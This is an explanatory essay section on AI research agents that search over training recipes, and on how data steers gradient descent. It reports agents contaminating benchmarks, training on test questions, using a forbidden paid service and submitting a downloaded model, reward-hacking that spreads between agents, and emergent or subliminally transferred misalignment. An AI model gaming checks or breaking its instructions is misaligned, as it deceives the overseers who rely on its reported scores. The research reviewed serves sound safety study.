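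The 89% calls for some caution, though, because a public copy of the function-calling benchmark labels its test questions as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice. Rank and colleagues found contamination among the agent's 12 runs on this benchmark, affecting three of the four base models. The checker should have replaced the score of any contaminated run with the untrained model's score, so the 89% presumably comes from a clean run, but the checker can miss contamination.

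A blind sweep could easily have made the same mistake. If a program picks training sets at random from a public library and one of them contains the test questions, the recipe that uses it will probably score highest.

Other violations were more deliberate. In a later round of tests, the checker flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. Some agents trained on test questions, and some wrote close copies of them. Others looked at which questions the model got wrong and wrote training data to target those weaknesses. Rank and colleagues count this practice as contamination, and the agent in the school mathematics example did much the same when it read the failed word problems and wrote data about converting units. One agent gave up on training and submitted a finished model it had downloaded.

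In another case, an agent used a paid service to generate training data, although its instructions prohibited this. It had acknowledged the restriction hours earlier, and Rank and colleagues suspect that the instruction was no longer in the text the model could read.

The top-scoring agent in the March version, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was also flagged most often for breaking rules, with 12 flags in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking, but only five agents were flagged, which is too few to establish one, and the second-place agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no flags.

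Despite their freedom, the agents rarely chose unusual training methods. All relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. A few Claude agents added a reinforcement learning stage. The agents spent most of their effort preparing data and adjusting settings, over as many as ten versions of the training script. Any edge solutions among these recipes were probably in the data.

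Agents can be very unreliable when the task calls for a new method. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five prize-winning or highlighted papers from 2025, removed each paper's own method from the code, and asked an agent running on GPT-5 to beat the older methods that remained. It succeeded in one of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the removed method. An outer loop keeps its best result, so an agent that usually fails can still be valuable if the runs are cheap.

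### When agents see one another's exploits

In a blind sweep, each trial is independent, so an exploit in one recipe doesn't make the next recipe more likely to contain one. When agents share a forum and copy one another's code, an exploit in one agent's recipe can spread to the others.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how much difference this makes in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these instructions to pass the faulty test.

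When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

If nine agents, the size of Wen and colleagues' team, work independently and each has a 7% chance of cheating, there is about a 48% chance that at least one will cheat, and the expected number of cheats is 0.63. If one agent's cheat is accepted and the other eight see it, the expected number is about 8.5. The rates behind these estimates come from one model and a very particular kind of problem, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen among research agents.

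A third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and held no examples to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions explaining that the check accepted any code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without the sentence, four of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. This one detail about the check was therefore enough to start the cheating, even though the instructions still included the rule against it.

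Score-guided search also spreads exploits, as it did in Oved and colleagues' transaction task. But an evolutionary search drops a candidate once its score falls, so a check that catches an exploit also stops it from spreading. Such checks work less well among agents. Vaid had each submission read by an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Unlike honest code, the rejected code still showed them how to pass the test.

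Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the latest unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent started cheating to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, no agent cheated in any of 3,055 submissions, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

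Warnings helped if they came early. When an honest agent used the team's chat to point out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat. If the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% copied it despite the same warning. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheaters to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

Five OpenAI models and two small open ones all cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This difference between models might not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied exploits far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how exploits spread than of how often agents come up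 with them.

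## The case that gradient descent decides what a model learns

Gradient descent sets the weights, however strange an agent's recipe is. If it leads to much the same model whatever the recipe, how cleverly the agent searches matters little. A much-discussed argument that supports this view is about evolution, so it needs some adapting before it applies to recipes.

### Pope's argument about evolution

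*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) responds to a prediction called the sharp left turn. It holds that the capabilities of AI systems will at some point jump in many areas at once, and that the techniques that kept the systems aligned with human aims will stop working. People who expect this often point to human evolution, because brains evolved slowly and then human abilities increased very quickly by evolutionary standards.

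Pope attributes the jump to evolution's two-loop structure. The outer loop, natural selection, adjusts a species' genes slightly with each generation. The inner loop is what an animal learns during its life. A brain that updates twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates before selection takes a single step. This learning was lost at death until human culture began passing some of it on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

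In Pope's view, AI developers have no such reserve to release. They put most of their computing into one big training run and little into searching over recipes, which he considers a very inefficient way to gain capabilities. A developer with a fixed budget does better to train one large model than millions of tiny ones with slightly different recipes. He cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI said that extensive tuning of such a large model was infeasible. OpenAI instead predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Pope doubts that all the tuning of GPT-4's recipe used as much computing as the final run.

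In a later comment, Pope added that white-box optimization, which uses information from inside a system as gradient descent does, controls the system better than black-box optimization. He thinks this is true even if the person running the optimization has no idea how the system works.

### From sudden gains to edge solutions

Pope was arguing about sudden gains in capability, but an edge solution doesn't require one. For example, a recipe that trains a model to guess small whole numbers can win the school mathematics benchmark without making the model more capable. We therefore have to add some steps to turn his argument into a case against edge solutions.

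For gradient descent to decide what a model learns, the outer loop that searches over training recipes must have little influence on the finished model. A developer that uses nearly all its compute on one run can't try many recipes, which limits that influence. We also have to assume that different recipes mostly produce similar models, since otherwise even a short search could find a very different one. Both assumptions must hold when an agent writes the recipes, not only when they are drawn at random. If they do, an unusual, high-scoring recipe will usually produce an ordinary model, perhaps a slightly better or cheaper one.

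Pope defended versions of the claims about computing and about recipes. He made an exception for AIs that change their own training data, as many research agents now do.

### Ten bits of selection

The objection is simplest to state in terms of information. Suppose the mathematics team trains 1,024 models with random recipes and keeps the best one. As with the hidden test labels earlier, keeping the best of *n* runs supplies at most log₂ *n* bits, or ten here.

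A score-guided search gets more information, though still not much. A benchmark of 500 problems has only 501 possible scores, so each run provides at most log₂ 501 bits, or about nine. Over 1,024 runs, that is roughly 9,200 bits, just over a kilobyte. The true figure is lower because most scores fall in a narrow range and are easy to predict.

Gradient descent fits billions of weights to trillions of tokens. Choosing the best of 1,024 recipes supplies 10 bits of information. If each of a billion weights picked up only one useful bit from the data, training would supply 100 million times as much. By this count, almost all the information in a trained model comes from gradient descent.

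This is correct as a statement about quantity, but a few bits can make an enormous difference. Flipping the sign of a reward takes one bit, and training will then make the best attempts less likely. Including the benchmark's own questions in the training data is also a one-bit choice. The ten-bit limit restricts how precisely a sweep can select a recipe, but not how much that choice changes the model, so the objection also depends on how similar the trained models are.

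### How alike models come out

James Betker (2023) put the claim very boldly in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, writing that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". He had trained generative models at OpenAI for almost a year and noticed how similar the results of his training runs were. Image generators with quite different designs, he wrote, produce the same images if they are large enough and train for long enough on the same data. He concluded that the architecture, settings and optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) only affect how efficiently a model comes to approximate its dataset.

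Betker was reporting an impression and gave no measurements. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested a related claim on more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. It compared each checkpoint's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. The two losses followed a curve: **test loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂**. E₁ and E₂ are the lowest text and test losses that models trained on a given dataset could reach, and K and κ set the curve's steepness and bend.

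The researchers then changed one part of the recipe at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve. Switching from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which has a very different architecture, hardly moved the curve, and neither did changing the model's size, the optimizer or the learning rate. Changing the pretraining dataset moved it substantially. So if two models train on the same data and reach the same loss, they will probably do about equally well on the tests, even if their recipes differ in other ways.

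However, a better learning rate can take a model further along the curve, to a lower loss, with the same amount of computing, which is most of what a developer wants from tuning. Some models that other researchers had trained fell clearly off the curve, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because those models share weights between their first and last layers.

Changing only the random seed usually has little effect on average scores. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights three times, each with a new random start and data order. Its average benchmark scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Training it on artificial strings of matched brackets before the ordinary text raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed, more than three times the largest difference between seeds. *The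 Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations between seeds of at most about half a point for models with 1.3 and 3.3 billion weights.

Models with similar average scores can still be quite different, though. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was consistent across seeds, apart from two runs at the largest size whose loss had spiked during training. But agreement on individual multiple-choice answers settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models would match on 25% of four-option questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they match on 62.5%. Some of the disagreement presumably comes from guessing, since models this small haven't learned many of the answers.

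*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models from some of the same runs. Early in training, the models' predictions become more alike as every model learns how common each word is. The predictions then diverge sharply as the models start to use context, even though all of them are getting better at predicting text. Later, the larger models slowly converge again, but the smallest never do. By the end of training, the models agree well on common words and on function words such as "the", but they disagree more on rare words than they did before training.

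Some abilities depend heavily on the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found tasks on which models of the same size split into a group that does well and a group that does badly. Larger models are more likely to be in the first group. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that such abilities appear suddenly during training, when a model learns the attention patterns a task needs (which earlier words to draw on). A developer who keeps the best of many seeds may therefore get an ability the other models lack, not just a lucky score.

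*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), a position paper, argues that the choice of optimizer affects what kind of solution a network reaches as well as how quickly it gets there. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that in financial forecasting, where the data contain very little signal, networks trained with different optimizers learned different functions even though their test errors were statistically indistinguishable. Ranking those networks by test error in an outer loop would give no basis for choosing among them.

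Pope made a narrower claim about values. He expected that replacing the popular optimizer Adam with a newer one, Lion, would have very little effect on how nice a language model is, whereas the choice of data would matter a lot. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) supports him. The researchers fine-tuned a chat model on risky financial advice, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Changing the learning schedule had little effect on how harmful the model became, which depended mainly on how closely it had fitted the data.

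But the same data can affect different starting models very differently. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly less aligned with both seeds, and three other models did so with only one seed. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the effect was small and went in opposite directions for the two seeds. Betker could reply that the starting models differ because of the data they trained on earlier. But a developer choosing a fine-tuning recipe still has to choose a starting model as well as the data.

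Together, these studies support the view that data matter more than seeds and settings for a model's average performance. They provide much weaker evidence about edge solutions, because nearly all the recipes they compared were conventional. We can't tell from comparing Llama and Mamba what would happen with a recipe that nobody would normally try.

### Networks found without gradient descent

If gradient descent decides what a network learns, then networks fitted to the same data by another method should turn out differently. Researchers have tested this with a method called guess and check. They draw all of a network's weights at random and keep the network only if it classifies every training example correctly. This is a random search over weights within a single recipe, unlike a blind sweep, which varies the recipe.

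Guess and check is slow. With 16 training examples and two possible labels, random guessing gets every label right about once in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, tries, and each extra example doubles that number. Peleg and Hein (2024) therefore used tiny training sets in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. In one experiment with 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7, random networks that fitted all 16 classified 82.8% of new images correctly, compared with 96.3% for networks trained by gradient descent.

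Chiang and colleagues had earlier found hardly any difference between the two methods. Peleg and Hein attributed this to the starting weights, which were so large that gradient descent practically stopped once it had fitted the training images. With those weights, it reached only 83.6%. They also found that widening the networks improved the results of gradient descent but not of guess and check. Adding layers worsened the results of both methods, so they attributed that effect to the architecture.

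In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues (2020) argued that what a network learns depends mostly on its design. They estimated how often gradient descent arrives at each function that fits the training data, and how often random sampling would. The two frequencies correlated remarkably well, and settings such as the batch size had only a secondary effect. But they had to approximate the sampling probabilities mathematically instead of drawing random networks.

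The amount of training data may explain much of the disagreement. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied small image classifiers in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The basic network has about 76,000 weights, so it has about 2^76,000 possible versions. They ran a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and tends to avoid combinations of training and test accuracy already known to be common. They estimated how many networks have each combination from how strongly the walk has to avoid it. Then they found the most common test accuracy among networks with a perfect training score, which is what guess and check would typically find.

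For the basic network on handwritten digits, they got these test accuracies:

| Training images | Random networks that fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap shrank in most of their comparisons as the training set grew. But for a deeper network on the same digits, it fell to 8.3 points at 300 images and then rose to 12.6 at 600. Whether networks need gradient descent to generalize may have no general answer. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which the answer depends on the network's width and depth.

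The shrinking gap weakens the claim that gradient descent decides what a network learns. If the method of fitting matters less when there is more data, then the data and the network's design, which are both parts of the recipe, account for more of the result. This is limited evidence, though, because a language model trains on trillions of tokens rather than 600 images, and nobody can run guess and check at that scale.

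### Where the computing goes

Pope's doubt about tuning costs looks wrong for more recent models, at least if we measure by spending. Epoch AI estimated, as mentioned earlier, that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

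OpenAI's share may have fallen further since. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

The 90% that OpenAI didn't spend on final runs also covers synthetic data, basic research and models it never released, so these figures don't show that it spent nine times as much on searching over recipes as on final runs. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer calculations. The OpenAI estimate also relies on press reports of investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. Still, Pope's picture of one big run with a little tuning around it doesn't fit any of the three companies.

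Much of the computing in experiments is gradient descent. When a developer trains two small models to compare data mixes, they pay for inner-loop steps, then discard the weights and keep only a conclusion about the recipe. In this respect, experiments resemble Pope's account of evolution more than his account of AI development, because each learner disappears and only a small adjustment to the next one survives. Unlike evolution, however, researchers and agents can write down what they learned, and this record can contain much more information than a slight shift in a species' genes.

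For the same reason, the split in compute between the outer loop and training doesn't measure the outer loop's influence. One cheap experiment on a small model can change the data used in a training run that costs a hundred million dollars.

### What a recipe contains before anyone selects it

The ten-bit limit applies only to selection. An agent also adds information when it writes a recipe. Suppose the mathematics team's agent writes 10,000 new word problems, each with 100 bits of content that nobody could have predicted from the others. The recipe then carries a million bits, even if the agent tries no other recipes and the team selects nothing. The agent gets this information from its own training, the benchmark problems it has read and the logs of earlier runs.

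The agent differs from a blind sweep because it chooses content to suit the metric, not because it adds more content. A program that strings random words together can also fill a file with a million bits, but they will have nothing to do with the metric. A sweep that picks one of 1,024 ready-made datasets makes only a ten-bit choice, but it brings in everything the dataset's authors put there.

We can measure the precision a proposer needs in bits, as log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the chance that a random draw hits the target. A 1-in-10,000 recipe takes only about 13 bits, but each further bit doubles the number of runs a sweep needs. A dataset that must have 100 particular yes-or-no properties, each with an even chance of coming out right, takes 100 bits, or about 10³⁰ random draws. An agent that knows which properties matter can write the dataset in one attempt.

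The agent may be wrong about which properties matter, and then most of its million bits are useless. The bits also have no effect on the model until gradient descent turns them into weights.

### AIs that choose their own training data

Pope thought AI progress could still speed up suddenly if AIs contributed enough to AI research, or if they sought out training data that would give them new abilities. He considered seeking out data riskier because it "allows strange feedback loops" that could lead an AI away from human-compatible values. This follows from his view that models get their values much more from data than from architecture or settings.

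He still thought the risk was manageable. Training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. He argued that since alignment techniques work on language models despite the enormous variety of internet text they learn from, any particular part of the data is unlikely to break those techniques. But he expected the longer-term effects of training new models on the output of older ones to be harder to predict. He also doubted that AIs could improve their data very much without running new experiments.

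In October 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz published *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. Pope had written that a developer could repeat what happened in evolution only by deliberately building an inner learner, giving it billions of times as much optimization power as the outer loop, and letting it run unsupervised. Mowshowitz objected that these conditions are stricter than necessary. He suggested that the inner learner might only need to be better at the optimization that matters, rather than billions of times more powerful. He added that it would behave the same way whether or not anyone had built it on purpose.

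Mowshowitz also thought that AIs doing research and gathering data are very much like human culture, in which people work out how to teach others and write material for them to learn from. By Pope's own account, that caused the jump in human abilities. Mowshowitz also argued that if a system's values depend on its data and training conditions, we shouldn't be comforted, because developers will keep changing both.

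This last point matters for edge solutions, though the dispute over billions has little bearing on them. Pope's strongest evidence that recipes don't matter much is about optimizers and architectures, and he says nearly the opposite about data.

Some people who are optimistic about gradient descent compare training to selective breeding rather than natural selection, which has no goal. A breeder chooses which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, much as a developer chooses the data and rewards. Most dog breeds get along with people, which suggests that selective breeding can go well. These optimists expect gradient descent to work better than breeding because it adjusts every weight directly, while a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear.

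However, breeding shows how far selection can go with very little information. Each choice of a mate supplies only a few bits, yet over many generations breeders have produced greyhounds and pugs from the same ancestors. Selecting for one visible trait can also cause harm. Pugs bred for flat faces often struggle to breathe, and an outer loop that ranks models by one benchmark could go wrong in a similar way. Unlike a breeder, an agent isn't limited to variations that happen to turn up, because it can write the training data itself.

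The outer loop chooses the recipe *r*, and gradient descent determines the resulting weights *w(r)*. Betker's claim and most of the studies of seeds and settings are about *w*. They suggest that training on the same data usually produces a similar model. Even if that is true, an agent can still find an *r* that nobody else would have tried. If anything, the choice of recipe matters more if Betker is right, because a search that includes the data then controls nearly everything in the model. A search over only learning rates and batch sizes would then gain little except efficiency.

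When the model trains on the 10,000 unit-conversion problems that the mathematics team's agent wrote, gradient descent determines whether it learns to convert units or only to recognize the benchmark's templates. But the model trains on those problems only because the agent chose them.

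## How training data steers gradient descent

Training data gives a recipe searcher much finer control over gradient descent than numerical settings do. The learning rate sets the length of each step, while the examples in the batch determine the step's direction, because each update uses the average of their gradients. The searcher can also choose from far more datasets than settings, since even a pool of 1,000 documents has 2^1,000 possible subsets.

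### The effect of one example

A model with two weights can show how a training example helps or hurts. Both weights start at 0. The target loss, which is the loss on the problems we care about, is (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 2)², so it starts at 5 with a gradient of (−2, −4). Training example A has a gradient of (−1, −1), so a step on A alone with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (0.1, 0.1).

We can estimate the effect on the target loss without taking the step. Multiplying the two gradients component by component and adding the results gives their dot product, (−1)(−2) + (−1)(−4) = 6. The estimate is then **fall in target loss ≈ learning rate × (example's gradient · gradient of the target loss)**, or 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. The actual fall is 0.58. With a learning rate of 1, the formula predicts a fall of 6, but the loss only falls by 4, because the formula treats a curved surface as a straight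 slope. (For a score that should go up, the sign is reversed.)

Example B has the gradient (2, 0). Its dot product with the target gradient is −4, so a step on B raises the target loss by about 0.4. A batch of A and B has an average gradient of (0.5, −0.5), and a step on it lowers the target loss by only about 0.1. A step on A alone lowers it six times as much.

The calculation is the same with billions of weights. A benchmark score has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change any answers. The team with the school mathematics benchmark could use the loss on the correct answers instead.

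*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) turned this estimate into TracIn, a method that adds up an example's effects over a training run. To save computing, TracIn uses only a few saved copies of the model, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this can make it less accurate. Odd examples with very large gradients can also get too much credit. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes a common fix, which compares the directions of the gradients and ignores their lengths.

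### Filtering, mixing and attribution

Developers often choose data without calculating gradients. They filter out text that looks bad and adjust the mix of sources, as the mathematics team did when it raised the textbook share. This gives them only crude control, because text that looks good isn't always useful to a model. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, cite experiments in which choosing web text for its similarity to a reference collection did no better than choosing at random. In long runs, unfiltered text can beat filtered text, because the smaller filtered set has to be repeated too many times.

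Attribution methods such as TracIn estimate which examples caused a behaviour, but acting on their scores can have little effect. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt by Coalson and colleagues to make a small language model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents cut it by 33%, but made the model considerably worse at predicting text. The scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and stray tokens in harmless documents. When Coalson's team instead penalized small clusters of tokens, about 2% of the total, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten with little loss of fluency.

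An example's past influence is also a poor predictor of its future value. A problem that taught the model to convert units is nearly useless once the model has learned how, but a harder problem may start to help only after that point.

A stricter test of attribution is to change the data and check the predicted effect. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed random 1% subsets from the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, retrained the model each time, and compared the new losses with their predictions. The correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. The predictions got worse as they removed more data, up to 20%, for the same reason the dot-product estimate failed with a large learning rate.

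These predictions are for a single run with the random seed fixed, since the data can't explain differences that come from the seed. For each test example whose loss they wanted to predict, Ilyas and Engstrom needed three to five times as much computing as it took to train the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) looks for a way to handle many test examples at once with less computing. The mathematics team could avoid most of the extra computing by averaging the losses on its 500 problems into a single target.

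### Differentiating through a training run

The method behind MAGIC gives an outer loop a number for every training example instead of one for the whole run. It treats the training run as one long calculation and calculates how the final target loss would change if each example counted slightly more or less. These slopes are called metagradients. For a run of one plain gradient step, they reduce to the dot-product formula. In a longer run, they also include how an early example changes the effect of later ones.

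The calculation works backwards from the last update to the first, so it needs the model's state at every step. Storing all these states takes too much memory. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) save only a few states and rerun parts of training to recover the others. They also had to alter the training code, because in ordinary training the slopes often change so erratically that they are useless.

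They then used metagradients to choose how many copies of each of 270,679 examples to include when fine-tuning Gemma-2B. The model scored 42.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 41.2% when it trained on all the data and 41.8% with an earlier selection method. The search showed signs of overfitting, which isn't surprising when so many counts are chosen using only a handful of target examples.

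Making a model worse was easier. Engstrom and colleagues reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78% by altering a small fraction of its training data. The best earlier attack had only reduced it to 91%.

Metagradients can also improve a metric that works badly as a training loss. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, which score chat replies, and wanted the scores to rank language models in the same order as people's votes. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly. Ordinary training reached 0.541, and training directly on a smooth version of the rank correlation reached 0.325. When they kept the ordinary loss in the inner loop and used metagradients to weight the examples for better ranking, the correlation rose to 0.625.

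Their example weights also worked on models up to 14 times larger than the one used to find them, so a developer can do the compute-intensive search on a small model. They also found that when attribution methods kept only a small part of the data, the preferred replies tended to be long, and they suspect that the reward models learned to use length as a shortcut.

### Writing data toward a chosen property

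Selection is limited to examples that already exist. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write new ones. This generator paraphrases Wikipedia articles, and a second model trains on the paraphrases. The metagradient measures how much each paraphrase moved the second model toward a chosen property, and this number is the generator's reward. The program then resets the second model and repeats the cycle.

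To test how precise this control is, Thrush and colleagues chose properties that nobody would want. In one experiment, the second model was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the target was a 21-by-21 patch of weights in its output layer. Training had to raise some of these weights and lower others so that the changes formed a QR code. After 200 rounds, ordinary training on the generator's paraphrases produced a code that scans.

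A smaller version of the experiment drew the number 67 with 42 weights. If each weight were equally likely to go up or down, independently, a random dataset would move all 42 in the right direction about once in 4.4 trillion tries. The first full run came close, and a second run with different articles got every weight right. The paraphrases still looked normal. This worked only when the researchers calculated metagradients through 96 training steps with the optimizer Adam. Rewards based on plain gradient descent failed, so the simple dot product would not have been enough.

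In another experiment, the aim was to lower the second model's loss on text in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The generator started writing its paraphrases in the target language, although the articles were in English and its English instructions didn't mention translation. These paraphrases are easy to interpret, unlike the ones that draw a number.

The method has so far worked only on small models, and the target must have a gradient. The generator follows gradients without any explanation of why a paraphrase helps, so the method isn't informed search. But it finds datasets that a blind sweep would almost never draw, and an agent that can run code could use it as a tool.

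### Emergent misalignment

A dataset may have other effects besides the one its developer intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment. In one example, the code copies a file and then lets every user of the computer change the copy. On new coding requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

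It also changed in ways unrelated to code. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. It suggested hiring a killer to a user who was tired of her husband. On a set of selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

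The effect depended on how the training data framed the insecure code. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the code the same but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for purposes such as teaching. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers suspect that the intent implied by an answer matters as well as its content.

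Other data has since produced similar results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of its answers from 0% to 40.7%. But the exact rates depend on how answers are scored. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which rescoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold changed the rate substantially. It adds that researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects.

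One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examined activations, the numbers that a network passes from layer to layer, and identified a small set of directions in them that existed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning used these same directions for each of four unrelated kinds of bad data. When the researchers blocked the directions during fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. When they added the directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. These results give good reason to think that the broad misalignment works through these directions, at least in the models tested.

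An outer loop whose metric covers only coding can't detect a change in the model's answers about marriage. Even a test with general questions can understate the misalignment, because Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked the model to reply in the form of code, as in its training data.

### Subliminal learning

Unlike the security flaws in the insecure code, what a model picks up in subliminal learning can't be found by reading the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, kept 10,000, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them. This student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training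 and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

Misalignment spread in the same way. The teacher was GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code, and the researchers also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. They repeated the experiment with written solutions to school mathematics problems, keeping only solutions with the right answer that another model judged harmless. About 8% of that student's answers were misaligned. A team that trains a mathematics model on another model's worked solutions could therefore make it misaligned without seeing any sign in the benchmark score.

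Cloud and colleagues proved that some transfer is almost inevitable when teacher and student start from the same weights. Two weights are again enough to show why. Suppose the model's output for some unrelated input is 2w₁ + w₂, and learning to like owls moved the teacher's weights by (0.1, 0.1), which raised the output by 0.3. A student that copies the teacher has to raise its own output, so gradient descent moves its weights in the direction (2, 1). The dot product of this direction with the teacher's move is positive (0.3), so the student also moves somewhat toward liking owls. The dot product can't be negative, because if the teacher had moved the opposite way, its output would have fallen and the student would have moved to lower its own output too.

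The proof covers a single small step, but real fine-tuning takes many. It also doesn't apply to a student that starts from different weights than the teacher, because the student's output then differs from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to owls. In the experiments, transfer between different models mostly failed, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights.

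Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied open models trained with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest when the size of this addition, called its rank, was intermediate, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. One student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without one. The rate before training was 8.9%.

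*Subliminal Steering* (2026) found transfer even when all the weights were trained, so LoRA isn't necessary for every form of the effect. But it created the teacher's trait by adding a fixed pattern to the teacher's activations instead of giving it an instruction, which may produce a stronger signal. The original experiments with open models may well be as fragile as Nief and colleagues found.

Abilities can pass through unrelated data too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and a student trained on those answers counted letters correctly up to 59.8% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a student of a teacher without that training. For an outer loop that optimizes for a higher score, this would be a gain from data that doesn't seem to teach the skill.

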